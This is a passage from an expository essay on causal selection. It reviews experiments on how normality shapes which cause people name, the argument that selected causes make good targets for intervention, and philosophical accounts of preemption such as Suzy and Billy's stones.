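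Knobe's formula predicts deflation because it adds a test of sufficiency. It keeps the idea that normality affects which alternatives people imagine, but drops the claim that being abnormal always makes a factor seem more like a cause. On this view, the 2009 rule is correct for conjunctive structures, including the fire, the pens and the wires, but not for causal selection in general. The argument that selection is useful would then need another part for disjunctive structures, where noticing the common factor might help because that factor produces the outcome most often.

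### When both balls are blocked

Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard (2020) tested the formula with animations, which Woodward describes. Two balls, A and B, roll toward a third ball, E. On the way, each meets a blocker that sometimes stops it. In some versions, both balls must reach E for it to go through a gate, and in others one is enough. Participants saw how often each blocker let its ball through, then chose which ball better explained what happened to E.

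When both balls got through, participants' choices fitted the formula. If E needed both balls, they overwhelmingly chose the one that the blocker usually stopped, but if one was enough, they chose the one that usually got through. The animations show no people, so this reversal doesn't depend on anyone approving or breaking a rule.

The formula's prediction was wrong when E needed both balls and the blockers stopped both. Stopping either ball was enough to keep E from going through the gate, so failure is disjunctive even though success is conjunctive. For example, if a blocker stops A in 90% of cases and B in 10%, stopping A scores 0.9 and stopping B scores 0.1. The formula therefore predicts that participants would choose the ball that usually got stopped, but they chose each ball half the time.

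### Three urns

Two factors allow only a few arrangements. Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, used games with more factors to compare the formula with their own model. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. One ball in ten is coloured in two of the urns, and nine in ten are coloured in the other two. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win. The formula therefore gives higher scores to the draws from the urns where coloured balls are common. But the 37 participants rated the draws from the urns where they are rare higher, at 6.45 against 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 9. This suggests that inflation can occur even when the outcome does not depend on any one factor.

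In Quillien and Lucas's model, people imagine many ways the game could have gone. For each draw, they keep the actual result with probability *s* and otherwise draw again at random. They then judge how much a draw caused the win by how strongly it correlates with winning across the imagined games. The use of correlation comes from Quillien (2020), which proposes that people look for causes that would carry over to other situations. The rule for imagining games comes from research on how people answer "what if" questions, so it wasn't designed to fit causal ratings.

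The best value of *s* was 0.73, which means that people mostly imagine games close to the actual one. If one ball in 20 is coloured and the player draws it, about 74% of the imagined draws from that urn will produce a coloured ball (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.05).

The model's most distinctive prediction concerns a game in which a player draws a ball from each of three urns and needs at least two coloured balls to win. One group of participants learned that the player had drawn three coloured balls, and another that the player had drawn a black ball from the third urn and coloured balls from the other two. The table compares their average ratings with the correlations the model gives when *s* is 0.73.

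| Coloured balls in the urn | Three coloured: rating | Three coloured: model | Black from third urn: rating | Black from third urn: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5.52 | 0.33 | 7.65 | 0.66 |
| 10 of 20 | 6.52 | 0.46 | 6.36 | 0.47 |
| 19 of 20 | 5.12 | 0.19 | – | – |

When all three balls were coloured, people chose neither the rarest draw nor the most common one. In most imagined games that the player could have lost, the first urn gives a black ball and the third a coloured one, so the middle urn decides the result. If the third ball was actually black, people tend to imagine it as black. The player then needs both of the other balls to be coloured, and the rarer one better predicts whether the player wins.

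When all three balls are coloured, Icard and Knobe's formula, using the urns' actual probabilities, gives the first urn a score of 0.05, the middle urn 0.48 and the third urn 0.50. Participants, however, gave the third urn the lowest rating.

### Woodward's simpler reading

Woodward thinks that inflation and deflation can explain the three-urn results without *s*. A player can win with two coloured balls from the first and second urns, the first and third, or the second and third. Any of these pairs is enough, so people should favour the most likely pair, which is the second and third. Both balls in that pair are necessary, so people should then favour the less likely ball, the one from the second urn. If the third ball is black, only the first two balls can have won the game, and people should choose the less likely of them.

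Woodward's reading gives the right answer for both groups and for the game with four urns. But it fails in another of Quillien and Lucas's games, which he does not discuss. To win, the player needs at least one orange ball and one purple ball. The orange urn has 95% coloured balls, and the two purple urns have 90% and 5%. The player draws a coloured ball from all three. The most likely way to win is with the orange ball and the purple ball from the 90% urn, and that purple ball is the rarer of the two. On Woodward's reading, people should choose it as the cause. They chose the orange ball instead, with an average rating of 7.44 against 6.17.

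The correlation model predicts this correctly. With two purple balls on the table, people seldom imagine a game with no purple, so in the games they imagine, winning depends mostly on orange. The necessity-and-sufficiency formula fitted the ratings in this experiment even better once Quillien and Lucas added their rule for imagining games, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80 for the correlation model. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people imagine games close to what happened, but it doesn't settle what they calculate from those games.

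A pinball game gives further evidence that people consider paths the ball did not take when judging causes. A flipper at the top sends the ball right, and a second flipper sends it into a winning bucket. A third flipper, on the left, never touches the ball. Participants gave the top flipper an average rating of 7.11 as a cause of the win when the unused flipper happened to point away from a bucket, but only 4.95 when it happened to point toward one. The unused flipper's usual direction also made a small difference: the top flipper's rating was 6.10 when that direction was away from a bucket and 5.91 when it was toward one.

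### Several causes at once

All these experiments asked about one factor at a time. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, asked 356 people about the game with three urns, and included questions about pairs of draws. Participants gave the rare draw and the common draw about the same rating when each was rated on its own. But they rated the middle and common draws together, which is how players of this game usually win, clearly higher than the middle and rare draws together. If people rated a pair by adding or averaging the ratings of its members, the two pairs would have received about the same rating. Konuk and colleagues conclude that people can judge a pair as a single cause.

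Their second experiment had two purple urns and two yellow ones, and John needed two balls of the same colour to win. In one round he drew both purple balls and one yellow ball. When asked about each purple draw separately, the 311 participants rated the rarer one higher. When asked about both purple draws together, 260 of them gave the highest possible rating. Adding the useless yellow ball to a group lowered the group's rating. People were still selective, but they left out the factor that did nothing and included both necessary ones. Some of the competition between causes may therefore come from questions that mention only one.

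Konuk and colleagues also asked participants why John lost. In one round, he drew a white ball from each of the four urns. One white ball from either purple urn is enough to rule out a purple win, and the same is true for yellow, so the models predict deflation, meaning higher ratings for the more likely white balls. Participants instead gave higher ratings to the less likely ones.

Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge explanations of a loss as if losing required a white ball from every urn, even though participants knew the rules of the game. They compare this with the sentence "The boys didn't do their homework", which English speakers usually take to mean that none of them did. When the researchers allowed for this stricter idea of losing, the correlation between the necessity-and-sufficiency formula and the ratings for this round rose from −0.42 to 0.87.

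The same idea might explain the blocked balls. If people sometimes think E's failure requires only one blocked ball and sometimes think it requires two, deflation and inflation could cancel out and leave an even split. Konuk and colleagues mention the case but do not model it.

### How people might do the sampling

The models predict people's ratings but don't explain how people arrive at them. In Quillien and Lucas's model, *s* is the number that best fits the ratings, and they do not claim that people literally draw samples. Also in 2026, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proposed a process that could produce the same mixture of the actual and the usual. In this process, people start from what happened and change details at random, one step at a time, gradually moving toward what is normal. Because this takes effort, they soon stop,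 while the cases they imagine still resemble the actual one. If this is right, people in a hurry should imagine cases closer to what happened.

To test the proposal, Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. Each student made 56 judgements, including what a mouse's other hormones would have been if one had been different, and whether D was present because of A, B or C. The step-by-step model and the model with *s* fitted the answers almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.675 and 0.676, so the experiment does not show which model is better.

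The students also differed widely in how much weight they gave to what had actually happened. For about a fifth of them, the best model gave it no weight. Both leading models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the group's average ratings of causes, but this fell to 0.73 when the researchers calculated it for each student separately. The models therefore predict a group's average answer much better than they predict which cause a particular person will select.

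## Do selected causes make the best targets for intervention?

People favour the rarer factor as the cause when an outcome needs both of two factors, and the more common one when either is enough. *Cause and Norm* defends only the first habit. Woodward describes a rationale that covers both. The factor people select is never a worse target for intervention than the other, and is sometimes much better, whether they want to bring about the outcome or prevent it.

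### A fire and two diseases

Woodward's examples are a fire that needs both a lit match and dry leaves, and a death that either of two diseases would cause. Suppose dry leaves are present 90% of the time and a lit match 10% of the time, independently. The chance of a fire is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose also that 30% of a population have disease D1 and 2% have D2, again independently, and that both diseases are always fatal. The risk of death is then 0.3 + 0.02 − (0.3 × 0.02) = 0.314. The table shows how these chances change if somebody makes one factor always present or always absent.

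| Factor | Outcome if nobody intervenes | Factor always present | Factor always absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (0.1) | Fire: 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Dry leaves (0.9) | Fire: 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D1 (0.3) | Death: 0.314 | 1 | 0.02 |
| D2 (0.02) | Death: 0.314 | 1 | 0.3 |

Anyone who wants a fire should supply the match, because the leaves are nearly always there already. Anyone who wants to save lives should get rid of D1. For the other two goals, both targets work equally well. Removing either the match or the leaves prevents every fire, and a poisoner who wanted to spread a fatal disease could use either one.

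The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the chance that one factor is present, *q* the chance that the other is, and *d* the share of occasions on which the first makes a difference to the outcome. In a conjunctive structure, the first factor makes a difference only when the other is present, so *d* = *q*. In a disjunctive structure, it makes a difference only when the other is absent, so *d* = 1 − *q*.

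- Making sure that the factor is present raises the chance of the outcome by (1 − *p*)*d*, since it changes something only when the factor would have been missing.
- Making sure that it is absent lowers the chance by *pd*.

Here *p* is the probability of the factor being changed, and *q* is the probability of the other factor. In a conjunctive structure, supplying a factor raises the probability of the outcome by (1 − *p*)*q*, which is larger for the rarer factor, while removing either one lowers it by *pq*. In a disjunctive structure, removing a factor lowers the probability by *p*(1 − *q*), which is larger for the more common factor, while supplying either one raises it by (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). So "better or no worse" holds for any two independent factors, provided that people can switch either one fully on or off with the same effort.

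The ties matter, though, because most of Hitchcock and Knobe's examples fall into one of them. The missing pens, the short circuit and the rejected paper are all bad outcomes that needed two factors, and people want to prevent them. Woodward, crediting Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, answers that selecting the rarer factor helps someone who wants to produce an outcome and does no harm to someone who only wants to prevent it. That makes selection sensible for people who don't yet know which they will want, but it gives little reason to select the rarer factor to the receptionist, who will only ever want to prevent the pens from running out.

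The calculation also doesn't cover broken rules. Woodward says the best intervention in the pen story is to change the professor's behaviour and so enforce the norm. But professors and administrative assistants both take pens regularly, so the case for changing only the professor's behaviour still rests on fairness.

### Learning from one case at a time

Someone who asks what caused last night's fire already knows that the match and the leaves were both there. How often each is present matters only for other nights. Woodward points out that judgements of actual causation are usually backward-looking, from an effect to its causes, whereas this rationale is forward-looking. He leaves open how the two fit together.

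In *Looking back to plan ahead* (2025), Morris and colleagues propose that judging particular past cases is an approximate way of working out what to do in future ones. Suppose a company wonders whether viral advertising sells products. To work this out directly, it would have to estimate a campaign's effect in every situation it might face, then average the results. It is easier to look at one product at a time, judge whether its campaign was what made it sell, and let these verdicts accumulate. According to *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal holds that the verdicts approximate the average likelihood that intervening on the cause would bring about the outcome.

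*Looking back to plan ahead* gives three reasons to think that causal judgements are suited to picking targets for intervention. People focus on rare factors that combine with common ones, they treat a factor's necessity as central, and they rely on the actual circumstances of the case.

In a hundred typical evenings, say, dry leaves are present on 90, somebody lights a match on 10, and both happen on 9, so there are nine fires. Each fire needed both the match and the leaves. The match therefore made the difference on 9 of the 10 evenings when somebody lit one, or 0.9, which is also the chance of a fire if somebody makes sure a match is lit. The leaves made the difference on 9 of the 90 evenings when they were present, or 0.1, which is also the chance of a fire if somebody makes sure there are leaves. People can keep this tally without calculating probabilities, by asking of each actual evening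 whether the fire would have occurred without the factor.

The tally estimates *d*, which is also higher for the factor people select in disjunctive structures. Among patients with D1, 98% would have lived without it, compared with 70% of patients with D2.

But each verdict in this tally is a but-for judgement that applies equally to the match and the leaves. Judging particular cases could therefore be useful even if none of the judgements were selective, which would leave Hitchcock and Knobe's question about selectivity unanswered.

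Selectivity may still be useful because people mostly ask about causes after something has happened. The match and the leaves were both present in all nine fires. Only the 81 evenings with leaves but no match and no fire distinguish them, and hardly anybody remembers such evenings. A sense of what is normal can stand in for that memory, because it already reflects how often leaves lie about harmlessly. Someone who uses it to judge causes will rank the match above the leaves after a single fire.

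Either way, the method can mislead if the sample of past cases is unrepresentative. If campers strike matches only on wet ground, almost none of their matches will start fires, and they will badly underestimate the chance that a match would start one in dry leaves. As with the fumigant and the birds, a past correlation can be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention.

### A game with two switches

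Kirfel and colleagues tested whether people's explanations point to good interventions. In their study, 590 people played a game show called "Flip or Flop", in which a blue switch comes on 80% of the time and an orange one 20%. Every participant played one part in which the outcome needed both switches and another in which either was enough. The outcome was winning a point for some participants and losing one for others.

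Participants first chose which switch they would change themselves, or said that both were equally good. Each had one of three kinds of intervention available:

- Hard: turn one switch on for certain (or off, if the aim was to avoid losing a point).
- Soft: raise or lower one switch's chance of coming on by 20 percentage points.
- Fixed: set one switch's chance to 90% (or to 10%, to avoid losing a point).

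Then participants saw a round in which both switches came on. A teammate would intervene in the next round. She knew how the game worked and that one switch came on more often, but not which one. Before choosing, she asked why they had just won or lost a point. Participants could answer that the blue switch had come on, that the orange one had, or that both explanations were equally good.

The table gives the chance of a good result after each intervention. The first figure in each cell is for changing the orange switch, which is usually off, and the second is for changing the blue one.

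| Intervention | Both needed, to win | Both needed, to avoid a loss | Either enough, to win | Either enough, to avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| Soft | 0.32 / 0.20 | 1 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.20 / 0.32 |
| Fixed | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

Under the usual pattern of selection, people would name orange when both switches are needed and blue when either is enough. The switch they name is the better target in eight of the twelve situations, equally good in two and worse in two. Both failures involve fixed interventions. When the team loses a point only if both switches come on, cutting blue's chance from 80% to 10% does more good than cutting orange's from 20% to 10%. So Woodward's guarantee no longer holds when people can only shift the odds of a factor, not switch it fully on or off.

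Participants' own choices of switch followed these figures closely and correlated at 0.87 with the predictions of a model based on expected results. Their explanations also varied with the goal and with what the teammate could do, so they did not simply cite the rare switch in one structure and the common switch in the other. In every condition, though, people said "equally good" more often when explaining than when choosing for themselves. When the intervention was fixed, the goal was to avoid a loss and either switch was enough, they mostly chose to change blue, but "equally good" was their most frequent explanation.

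Kirfel and colleagues explain the difference as a compromise between relevance and accuracy. An explanation is relevant to the extent that the teammate will do well if she changes the switch it names. The most accurate answer is "equally good", since the outcome depended on the two switches in the same way. In their model, each answer has a score of

0.84 × relevance + 0.16 × accuracy

and the probability of giving it is proportional to exp(3.51 × score). The researchers chose the numbers that best fitted the data. Take the hard intervention when the team needs both switches to win. Naming orange scores 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67, naming blue scores 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17, and "equally good" scores 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.58. The model turns these scores into probabilities of 53%, 9% and 38%. Over all the conditions its predictions correlated with people's explanations at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a model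 that used relevance alone and 0.47 for one that used accuracy alone.

The game makes precise the claim that selection adds something to causal structure. Zarah already knows the structure. If her teammate tells her that both switches were causes, she has to guess, and in the hard version where both switches are needed she wins half the time. If he says "because the orange switch turned on" and she acts on it, she wins 80% of the time.

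It is less clear how far the results apply to ordinary causal judgement. Participants had just worked out the best switch, and they knew what their teammate wanted and what she could do. Someone who says that a spark caused a fire often doesn't know what the listener wants or can do. The two situations in which the usual pattern favours the worse target would be the best test, but the choice made little difference there (0.92 against 0.98). With its fitted parameters, the model predicts that only 29% of people would prefer the explanation citing the better switch and 24% the one citing the worse, while nearly half would call the two equally good.

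The results also fit awkwardly with the account in *Cause and Norm*, which says that people apply a standard of normality and only a theorist notices that this is useful. In the game, people seem to adjust their explanations to the intervention. Perhaps they fall back on normality when they don't know the listener's goal. The table suggests that this would work well. If a speaker knows that both switches are needed but thinks all six combinations of goal and intervention are equally likely, naming orange leads to a good result 79% of the time on average, and naming blue 57%. When either switch is enough, the two figures are reversed.

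### Malnutrition and the infection that killed

Woodward describes a case with more factors than the two-switch example, in which selection seems to lead people away from the best target for intervention. Malnutrition does not kill by itself, but it weakens the immune system, and a malnourished person may then die of any one of many infections. When someone dies this way, Icard and colleagues' formula predicts that people will name the infection as the cause, because malnutrition is fairly common and the particular infection is rare. Doctors and coroners who fill in death certificates very likely do the same.

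Suppose that 20% of people are malnourished, that there are ten such infections, that each strikes 5% of people independently, and that malnutrition combined with any of them is always fatal. About 40% of people catch at least one infection, so the risk of death is 0.2 × 0.40, or about 8%. Eliminating the infection that killed this patient would reduce the risk only to 7.4%, because most of the people it spares are not malnourished, and some of those who are would catch another infection. Eliminating malnutrition would reduce the risk to zero. Yet the formula gives the infection a higher score (0.96) than malnutrition (0.81).

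Woodward calls malnutrition a robust cause, meaning one that would produce its effect under many different conditions. If this infection had not occurred, another might have, and the patient could still have died. But nothing similar would have replaced malnutrition. Woodward thinks this difference would be a reason to select malnutrition even if it were rare.

One of two possible replies for Hitchcock and Knobe is to describe the case differently. If the second factor is "some infection or other", with a 40% chance, then malnutrition is the rarer of the two, and the formula gives it the higher value, 0.88 against 0.68. But people who see a patient die of pneumonia will think of pneumonia, and the theory gives them no reason to think of infections in general. The example of the reviewer who hated "and" raised the same question about how to describe a case.

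The other reply is that malnutrition violates a norm, because people ought to have enough to eat. Woodward anticipates part of this reply and answers that an infection departs from healthy functioning just as much. That answer covers norms of proper functioning but not moral ones. Many people think it is wrong that anyone goes hungry, and few think the same about bacteria. If moral norms count towards normality, as Hitchcock and Knobe say, these people may well name malnutrition as the cause. Woodward knows of no experiments on cases of this kind, so it is uncertain how far people's judgements are mistaken here.

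The best target also depends on who is choosing it. A doctor whose malnourished patient already has pneumonia should treat the pneumonia at once, and a death certificate that names pneumonia records what the hospital failed to stop. A health ministry planning for next year would find it more useful to identify malnutrition as the cause. Woodward says public health researchers are likely to select malnutrition if they select any cause.

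### When the best target costs too much

Woodward observes that defenders of the intervention rationale usually consider only how often each factor occurs, although the best intervention surely depends on how easy each factor is to change. A lit match is a good target on both counts, since it is rare and anyone can produce one. Lightning is a poor target despite being just as rare, because nobody can produce it.

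Which of the two diseases is the better target depends on the cost of intervening. In a population of 1,000, eliminating D1 prevents 294 deaths and eliminating D2 prevents 14. If each takes a single campaign, D1 is the better target unless its campaign costs more than 21 times as much. If doctors instead have to treat patients one by one, they must treat 300 people for D1 and only 20 for D2, and each treatment saves an average of 0.98 lives for D1 and 0.7 for D2. D2 is then the better target if treating a patient for D1 costs more than 1.4 times as much as treating one for D2. Most of D1's advantage came from the larger number of people who have it, which matters much more to a government with a large budget than to a clinic that can afford only twenty treatments.

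*Cost and Actual Causation* (2017) argues, in reply to Hitchcock and Knobe, that the concept of actual causation serves to minimise the costs of intervening. The paper attributes three features to actual causes. One is abnormality, which serves to keep down the cost of risk, and the other two keep down other costs. The paper builds a definition from all three and applies it to 66 cases from the literature, where it matches intuitions better than some rival definitions do. This is evidence about which events people are willing to call causes, but philosophers' examples can't show whether those events were also the least costly to change.

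Woodward suggests testing experimentally whether people are less inclined to select a factor as a cause when it is harder to change. If they are not, their selections do not reflect how difficult a factor is to change, which anyone planning an intervention needs to know.

### Indifference about the blocked balls

In Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, people had no preference when ball E needed both A and B to reach it and the blockers stopped both. If A's blocker stops it 90% of the time and B's stops it 10% of the time, E goes through the gate 9% of the time. Dealing with A's blocker would raise the chance to 90%, while dealing with B's would raise it only to 10%. These are the same figures as for the match and the leaves. A's blocker is clearly the better target for someone who wants E to go through, but people's judgements don't favour it.

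Woodward acknowledges that this counts against the intervention account if people are thinking about how to prevent what happened. Stopping either ball is enough to keep E out, so the two would be equally good targets and it would make sense for people to be indifferent between them. In a footnote he considers the opposite assumption, that people are thinking about how to make the outcome happen again.

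This defense is hard to accept because the assumption gives the wrong answer elsewhere. When either ball is enough and both get through, the two are also equally good targets for making the outcome happen again, yet people choose the ball that usually gets through. The account fits both results only if people want to repeat the outcome in one case and prevent it in the other. Woodward points out that the blocked balls belong to a conjunctive structure, where people generally seem to think about repeating the outcome, but he does not explain why the structure should determine what they want. The account is difficult to refute if its defenders can decide what people's goals were after seeing their answers. Kirfel and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants the goal, but nobody seems to have repeated the animation experiments that way.

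### Correcting the way people select causes

Woodward accepts that the selections people make sometimes differ from those they ought to make, given that they want to identify the best interventions, but he does not conclude that the intervention account is mistaken. In the malnutrition case, he thinks there is "much to be said" for selecting malnutrition, even if most people would name the infection. The account can then be used to criticise some of the ways people select causes and to suggest reforms.

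In one respect this helps Hitchcock and Knobe. The claim that selection leads to good targets would be trivial if the best target were by definition whatever people select. The calculations for the fire, the diseases and the infections provide a standard that people's selections can fail to meet, which makes the claim informative.

But each correction also weakens the case for the concept people actually have. Hitchcock and Knobe want to show that a concept sensitive to normality is worth keeping. If people could learn to name malnutrition, or whichever factor is easiest to change, the intervention standard would be the useful one, and normality would be a rough substitute for it. The substitute may still be worth having, because people can apply it quickly and without knowing what anyone will want to do. How good it is depends on how often it agrees with the standard in ordinary life. The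 result of eight out of twelve game show situations can't show this, because the researchers chose the situations to vary the answer.

Whether a departure from the standard counts as a mistake depends on what people are trying to do when they select causes. Woodward takes seriously the idea that they are trying to track or convey information that serves some goal. If the goal is to find good targets, a coroner who writes "pneumonia" has failed at their own aim and has a reason to change. On Hitchcock and Knobe's view, people who name causes are not looking for targets. If so, the coroner has applied the concept correctly, and a reformer who wants "malnutrition" on the certificate is asking for a different concept.

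## Does the argument explain judgements about preemption?

In cases of preemption, the concept people have differs even more from the one that would best guide interventions. Hitchcock and Knobe raised their question with such a case, in which Assassin poisoned Victim while Backup stood ready, so their answer should cover it. Enno Fischer (2023) argues in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* that their answer fails to cover such cases.

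### Two stones and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives a split second earlier and breaks it. Billy's stone flies through the place where the bottle stood, and would have broken it if Suzy's had not. People say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. Philosophers call this late preemption because Billy's stone is already on its way when Suzy's breaks the bottle, whereas Backup never poisoned the drink.

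| | Billy throws | Billy does not throw |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy throws | Bottle breaks | Bottle breaks |
| Suzy does not throw | Bottle breaks | Bottle survives |

Anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both Suzy and Billy. If they changed places, the table would stay the same, so the table gives no reason to care whose stone arrived first.

Normality doesn't distinguish the two throws either. Fischer takes Hitchcock and Knobe to mean that a cause is something that would make a difference in a more normal version of the situation. This works for the fire, since there is normally oxygen but no spark. But in the normal version of the bottle story, nobody throws anything, and adding either Suzy's throw or Billy's would break the bottle.

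The poisoning case has the same problem. If we remove either Assassin or Backup from the scenario, the death depends on the other. Both men were doing something abnormal, so we can't use normality to decide which of them to remove.

### A definition that separates Suzy from Billy

Hitchcock later helped to write a definition that gives the right answer. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015), Halpern and Hitchcock add normality to an earlier definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. In plain words, one event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

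- **Occurrence:** the event and the outcome both happened.
- **Alternative:** there is another way things could have gone in which neither happened. To find it, we may also change other factors or hold them fixed, but the result must be at least as normal as what actually happened.
- **Path:** if we put the event back and keep any or all of those other changes, the outcome still occurs. It must do so even if we hold factors on the path from the event to the outcome at their actual values.
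- **No extras:** the event contains nothing superfluous. Striking a match may cause a fire, but striking a match and sneezing does not.

Suzy's throw meets all four. Suppose neither of them throws. The bottle survives, and this is at least as normal as two people throwing stones at it. If we put Suzy's throw back, her stone hits the bottle and breaks it, as it actually did.

Billy's throw passes the first two conditions in the same way but fails the path condition. If we restore his throw while Suzy still does nothing, his stone would ordinarily hit the bottle. But his stone did not actually hit it, and the path condition lets us hold that fact fixed. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Similar reasoning implies that Assassin is a cause of Victim's death and that Backup's readiness to act is not.

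The normality requirement rules out oxygen as a cause of the fire, because a world without oxygen is much less normal than one with a fire in it. Halpern and Hitchcock also use normality to rank causes. For each cause, they take the most normal alternative world that shows the outcome depending on it. The more normal that world is, the more willing people should be to name the cause.

Normality also matters in another kind of case. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. Most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Yet the equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, where it seems reasonable to call both causes. The antidote makes a difference only if the assassin poisons the coffee. The relevant alternative is therefore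 less normal than what happened in one way, because there is a poisoner, and more normal in another, because there is no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock allow that two situations may not be comparable in normality. If these two are not, the alternative is not at least as normal as what happened, so the antidote does not count as a cause.

### Which conditions help someone who wants to intervene?

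Fischer goes through these conditions and asks whether a person choosing an intervention would want each one.

The occurrence condition is useful to a doctor because bad posture, lack of exercise and a slipped disc can all cause back pain, but the treatment depends on which of them this patient has. It is less obviously useful once the damage is permanent, as with a broken bottle. The condition against extras saves effort. With the alternative condition, someone guarding the bottle can see that stopping Suzy would help if they also dealt with Billy. The normality requirement is useful for the reasons Hitchcock and Knobe gave, except in cases such as lightning and meteors, which nobody can stop.

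The path condition is the one that excludes Billy, but Fischer finds no use for it here. The guard learns from it that Suzy's stone did the damage, but still has to stop both stones to prevent such damage.

One defence is that we can see Suzy's stone break the bottle, whereas we have to work out whether Billy's throw was hard and accurate enough. Fischer thinks this may explain why people concentrate on Suzy, but not why they should, since the story stipulates that Billy's stone would have hit. Concentrating on her may even be a mistake. Suppose Billy hits 80% of the bottles he aims at and Suzy hits 20%, independently of each other, and that this time both throws were accurate and hers was quicker. If both throw at the next bottle, it has an 84% chance of breaking. Stopping Suzy reduces this to 80%, while stopping Billy reduces it to 20%.

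Another defence uses Halpern's later definition of cause, under which we may hold other factors at their actual values but not change them. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the bottle's breaking depends on it if we hold fixed that Billy's stone does not hit, whereas Billy's throw does not count because we would have to change what Suzy did. Perhaps it takes less effort to keep a factor as it was than to change it, which would make Suzy the easier target. Fischer replies that targeting Suzy takes no less effort. Once somebody has stopped her, the only way to "keep" Billy's stone from hitting the bottle is to block the stone or take the bottle away, which stopping Billy would have required anyway.

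Another of Fischer's examples gives people who care only about intervention a reason to keep the path condition. A prisoner will die if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own. A does not load B's gun and B does not shoot, but C loads and fires his own gun, and the prisoner dies. Without the path condition, A's *failure* to load the gun would be a cause of the death, because there is an alternative in which A loads it, C does not shoot and the prisoner lives. But someone trying to save the prisoner should stop C and need not bother with A.

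The same difficulty arises whenever we may change any other factor we like. A dog's barking is then a cause of the broken bottle, since the bottle survives when the dog is quiet and nobody throws. A weaker version of the path condition would prevent this. It would require the outcome to occur when we put the event back, but would let the factors along the event's path change as they naturally would. The barking and A's failure to load both fail this test. Billy's throw passes, because his stone would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. The weaker condition therefore gives the guard both targets, but it also counts Billy's throw as a cause, which everybody denies.

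### Paths and plans

Hitchcock gave a different answer in *Actual Causation: What's the Use?* (2017), an essay that Shimizu (清水) summarises in Japanese. In his version of the story, Billy throws his stone only if Suzy does not throw hers. Suzy's throw affects the window along two paths. It breaks the window directly, and it protects the window by keeping Billy from throwing. These effects cancel out, so the window breaks whether or not she throws. But if we hold fixed that Billy does not throw, only the direct effect remains, and whether the window breaks depends on Suzy's throw.

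Hitchcock calls this kind of influence a path-specific effect and thinks that claims about actual causation identify such effects. It is natural for people looking back to hold fixed that Billy did not throw, since he didn't, but people looking ahead have no reason to assume that he won't.

Somebody who has only one decision to make doesn't need this information. If Suzy just wants the window broken, she can reason that it will break whether or not she throws, so her choice doesn't matter. Chris wants to save the window. Stopping Suzy won't achieve that on its own, but if he plans to stop Billy as well, he needs to know what stopping Suzy would do given that later step, which is a path-specific effect.

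Hitchcock's more realistic example is a city council that is considering a law to make cyclists wear helmets. It wants fewer head injuries, but also more cycling and no increase in accidents. Helmets protect heads, but the law may put people off cycling because helmets are expensive and unflattering, and it may lead to accidents if cyclists take more risks or drivers overtake them more closely. Suppose helmets would prevent 30 head injuries a year, while closer overtaking would cause 35. The law alone would then add five injuries a year. If the council also built cycle lanes to keep cars away from cyclists, the law would prevent 30. Refunds and advertisements showing a local celebrity in a helmet could stop the law from putting people off cycling.

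Shimizu reports that Hitchcock offers this to explain why people are interested in actual causation, not to analyse it. He also warns that acting on one path-specific effect without the rest of the plan can backfire, as the helmet law would without the cycle lanes.

Fischer accepts that such knowledge helps people to plan, but denies that it explains why they treat Suzy and Billy differently. If Billy's stone had arrived first, he would have been the cause, and the guard would have needed the same plan.

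This reply works best when both stones are in the air, as in the bottle story, where Billy's stone is a threat from the start. In Hitchcock's version and in the poisoning, the backup is still waiting and becomes an immediate threat only after somebody stops the first attacker. A planner who learns who the actual cause was in these cases also learns something about the order of events, and can see that stopping the first attacker will set off the backup, who must then be stopped too. In his dissertation, *Actual Causation* (2021), Fischer concedes that late preemption shows the limits of intervention-based accounts in general, including his own.

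### What Suzy and Billy deserve

The distinction may have some other use. Fischer suggests that it may help us assign responsibility, and changes the story so that more is at stake. Suzy and Billy are now assassins who work for different clients and don't know about each other. They fire at the same victim almost simultaneously, and Suzy's bullet hits him first and kills him instantly. Whether it matters that she was the cause depends on what we think responsibility is for.

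The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that we hold people responsible to influence behaviour. Punishment, he wrote in *Problems of Ethics*, "is an educative measure" that gives the wrongdoer a motive not to reoffend and discourages others. On this view, Suzy and Billy need the same treatment. Both tried to kill someone and might try again, and the split second between their shots is no evidence of which of them is more dangerous.

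Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, is a retributivist, which means he thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that it is good in itself for them to receive it. Moore argues that if two people try equally hard to kill an innocent person, the one who succeeds deserves more punishment. He appeals to how people feel about near misses. Someone in Billy's position could appropriately feel relieved not to have killed the victim, thinking "as luck would have it, I didn't". The death was Suzy's doing, even though the victim would have died without her.

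Moore's view gives the path condition a purpose, which is to separate the person who did the wrong from the one who only attempted it. But many philosophers deny that luck can affect what people deserve, and some offer other explanations for the feelings Moore relies on. Without taking sides, Fischer claims only that if we assign responsibility as retributivists do, we need a concept of cause that excludes Billy.

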